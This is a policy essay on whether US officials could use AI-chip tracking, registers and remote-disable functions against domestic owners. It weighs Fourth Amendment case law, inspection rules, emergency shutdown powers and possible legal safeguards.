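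The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Like the moratorium bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Representative Greg Casar, its House sponsor, wants a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Even this narrower ban would need some way to check what happens inside AI laboratories. A 2025 Senate bill would require an oversight plan that includes proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

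### What does the Constitution protect?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and often requires officials to get a warrant from a judge. Chip owners' main difficulty is that other companies often hold the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people had no Fourth Amendment protection for bank records or the phone numbers they dialled, because they had shared that information with a business. On the same reasoning, officials could get a cloud company's billing records, or Nvidia's list of a customer's chips, without a warrant, often using only a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence).

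*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, which gave them nearly 13,000 location points. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining these records was a search and that officials generally need a warrant for them, even though the phone company held them. People can't easily live without a phone, and it goes almost everywhere they do, so its location history can reveal visits to a doctor, a church or a lover.

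*Carpenter* probably gives the owner of a data centre little help, because a server stays in its rack and its location history reveals very little about anyone's private life. The majority also called its decision narrow and did not address ordinary business records or methods used for national security. The case would be far more useful to someone whose gaming computer reported its position, or whose cloud account showed what they had worked on every night for a year.

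Owners might have a stronger argument under an older, property-based test. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, and the Court called this a search because they had intruded on his property to gather information. A data-centre owner could argue that a government order to install tracking software on its servers is a similar intrusion. A ping to a program the owner had chosen to install would be harder to challenge on those grounds.

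Inspections follow different rules. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused them entry, though they did not need evidence of a crime to get one. The Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated industries, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels. It also struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because they had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first.

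AI data centres are not on that list, and *Patel* suggests that the government could not demand their customer lists on the spot. A law requiring regular reports would be easier to defend in court. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court allowed an agency to demand reports from companies if the demand was within the agency's legal authority, reasonably clear and relevant to its work.

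| | Company's data centre | Person's computer at home | Person's cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry or search | Consent or a warrant, which need not involve suspicion of a crime | A warrant based on probable cause, with narrow exceptions | Officials normally go to the provider |
| Records of equipment and hours used | Agencies can often demand reports if a law allows it | Private owners rarely have to report anything | A subpoena or court order to the provider is often enough |
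| The work itself | Officials can demand relevant documents, and the company can object in court | A warrant | Usually a warrant |

These protections restrain only the government, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply if Nvidia collects readings for its own purposes. It does apply if officials push a company into collecting them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, partly because federal rules had encouraged the tests. An American customer could use that case if it could show that the government was behind a tracking requirement in a supplier's contract. That would be hard to prove if officials had applied the pressure in a few phone calls.

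### A national register of large clusters

If the Commerce Department wanted a list of every American cluster that would have passed the 2023 reporting threshold, what it would need would depend on how thoroughly it wanted to check what companies reported.

| Action | New law? | New firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask companies to report voluntarily | No | No |
| Order them to report | Perhaps not, if the Defense Production Act applies | No |
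| Publish details and inspect the sites | Yes | No |
| Check the list with regular location pings | Yes, unless suppliers impose it by contract | Software at least, and possibly firmware |

The moratorium bill shows that a register can cover data centres without tracking chips. The Energy Department would report every quarter on each AI data centre and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists energy and water use, emissions, wages and financing among the details to be reported for each facility. Neighbours might learn more from such a register than from any list of chips, and customers would lose very little privacy.

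Officials could also assemble much of the list from other companies' records. Nvidia and the server makers know whom they sold to, and Fleet Intelligence holds an inventory for each customer that uses it. An agency would still need legal authority and a proper reason to subpoena these records. BIS can issue subpoenas to enforce export rules, but a general wish to locate American clusters would be a poor reason to use that power. A new statute or a revived presidential order would solve that problem.

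The chip mechanisms would become useful once officials stopped trusting the reports. A company might leave out a building, or split one cluster into two smaller ones on paper. Regular pings from chips with known serial numbers would help catch this. That would repurpose the export tool, but the change would be fairly mild for large companies, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is already hard to hide.

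Smaller owners have more reason to worry about the threshold. If officials used the remote-access rule's figure, equal to 758 H200s, for a domestic register, the threshold would be about 67 times lower than in 2023, and the register would cover many universities and smaller cloud companies. If the law let an agency adjust the threshold, the agency could make this change without a public decision.

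### An order to disable one company's chips

Suppose officials believe that an AI company in Texas is about to release a model that would help people make biological weapons. The company owns 20,000 chips, and the government wants them shut off today.

The simplest method is to order the company to shut down its machines, which its staff could do in hours without any special function in the chips. The difficulty is legal. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. A president who ordered a private company to stop computing would face the same objection unless a statute supported the order. The 2026 bill on shutting down AI models would provide one, but it is not law. If the company had broken an existing law,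 a court might order it to stop.

If the company rented its chips, the government could ask the cloud provider to suspend the company's account, which the provider's contract might allow. If the provider agreed, this could happen the same afternoon, without a statute or a change to the chips. Many start-ups are more exposed to account suspension than to any kill switch.

Going through Nvidia would be the hardest way to stop the chips. Nvidia would have to write and sign firmware that disabled them, and the Texan company would have to install it. A company that had already defied an order to shut down would decline the update.

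It is also unclear whether the government could force Nvidia to write the firmware. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to create software that would help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the order went beyond the court's powers and would endanger all its customers. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to order similar help. The FBI then found another way into the attacker's phone and dropped its demand, so no higher court settled the question. Congress could settle it for chips by passing a law that required manufacturers to help.

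Expiring licences would make it much easier to stop a US company from using its chips. The hard legal and technical work would have been done years earlier, when Congress or BIS set up the system, perhaps for exports only. Stopping one company would then require only a decision not to sign its next 20,000 licences.

A month in court with its chips idle would cost the company about $29 million in lost computing, at $2 an hour for each chip. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but courts allow the government to act first in an emergency. Officials might claim an emergency that didn't exist, and a small company could be out of business by the time a judge disagreed.

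### Which safeguards would work?

The clearest protection would be a law that banned domestic use outright, and it would need much stronger wording than the clause in the June amendment. It might say that no federal agency may require, request, buy or use data from a tracking or logging function on a chip in the United States, or disable such a chip remotely, under this or any other law. Without the words "request" and "buy", an agency could obtain from Nvidia data it was not allowed to demand from the owner. The ban should also let owners sue, since the Chip Security Act would exempt Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court challenges.

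Congress could repeal the ban, but only by voting in public. Regulators extended wiretap rules to internet providers without such a vote. A total ban would prevent officials from using a location check to find stolen chips, so there should be an exception for owners who ask for help. Consent in a supplier's standard contract should not count as asking. Anyone who wants domestic monitoring of dangerous AI would oppose the ban altogether, but it seems reasonable to require them to persuade Congress to repeal it.

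Warrants protect people well when officials want a particular customer's records. They can also work for inspections, as they do at American chemical plants, which accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. US law requires a warrant if the plant's owner refuses consent, and treaty inspectors could enter AI data centres on similar terms. Warrants are less useful against a system that pings every chip every week, because the information already exists before anyone asks a judge for it. A short limit on how long the operator may keep those records would protect people better.

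An expiry date would make Congress review the system after, say, five years. Such dates have a mixed record. The NSA once used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress let that section lapse in 2020. But Congress renewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The firmware would also stay on the chips after the law expired. The chips could stop responding to checks on the same date, unless their owners installed an extension.

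CSET recommends an independent operator for the landmark servers, which would keep routine records from the government unless the operator received a subpoena. The operator's charter could also require it to ignore any serial number that the chip's owner had registered in the United States, but a smuggler could exploit that exemption by registering chips there before shipping them to China.

The published code of the Fleet Intelligence agent does not include the chip's closed firmware. Publishing the firmware too would make secret activation much harder, but it would not prevent a function that the law requires. Baker and colleagues also want the chip's security hardware to use thoroughly tested, open-source designs, which leading AI chips do not yet have.

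Leaving out the disabling function is the best protection against a remote shutdown, because it undercuts the first of the four claims. The maker could still add the function if it can replace the firmware, but owners would have good reason to refuse that update. Regulators would be unable to stop a smuggled chip once it was abroad, and advocates of a global pause on AI would lose one of their main tools. The omission would not weaken the Chip Security Act, because an inspector or a ping can show that a chip is missing without being able to turn it off.
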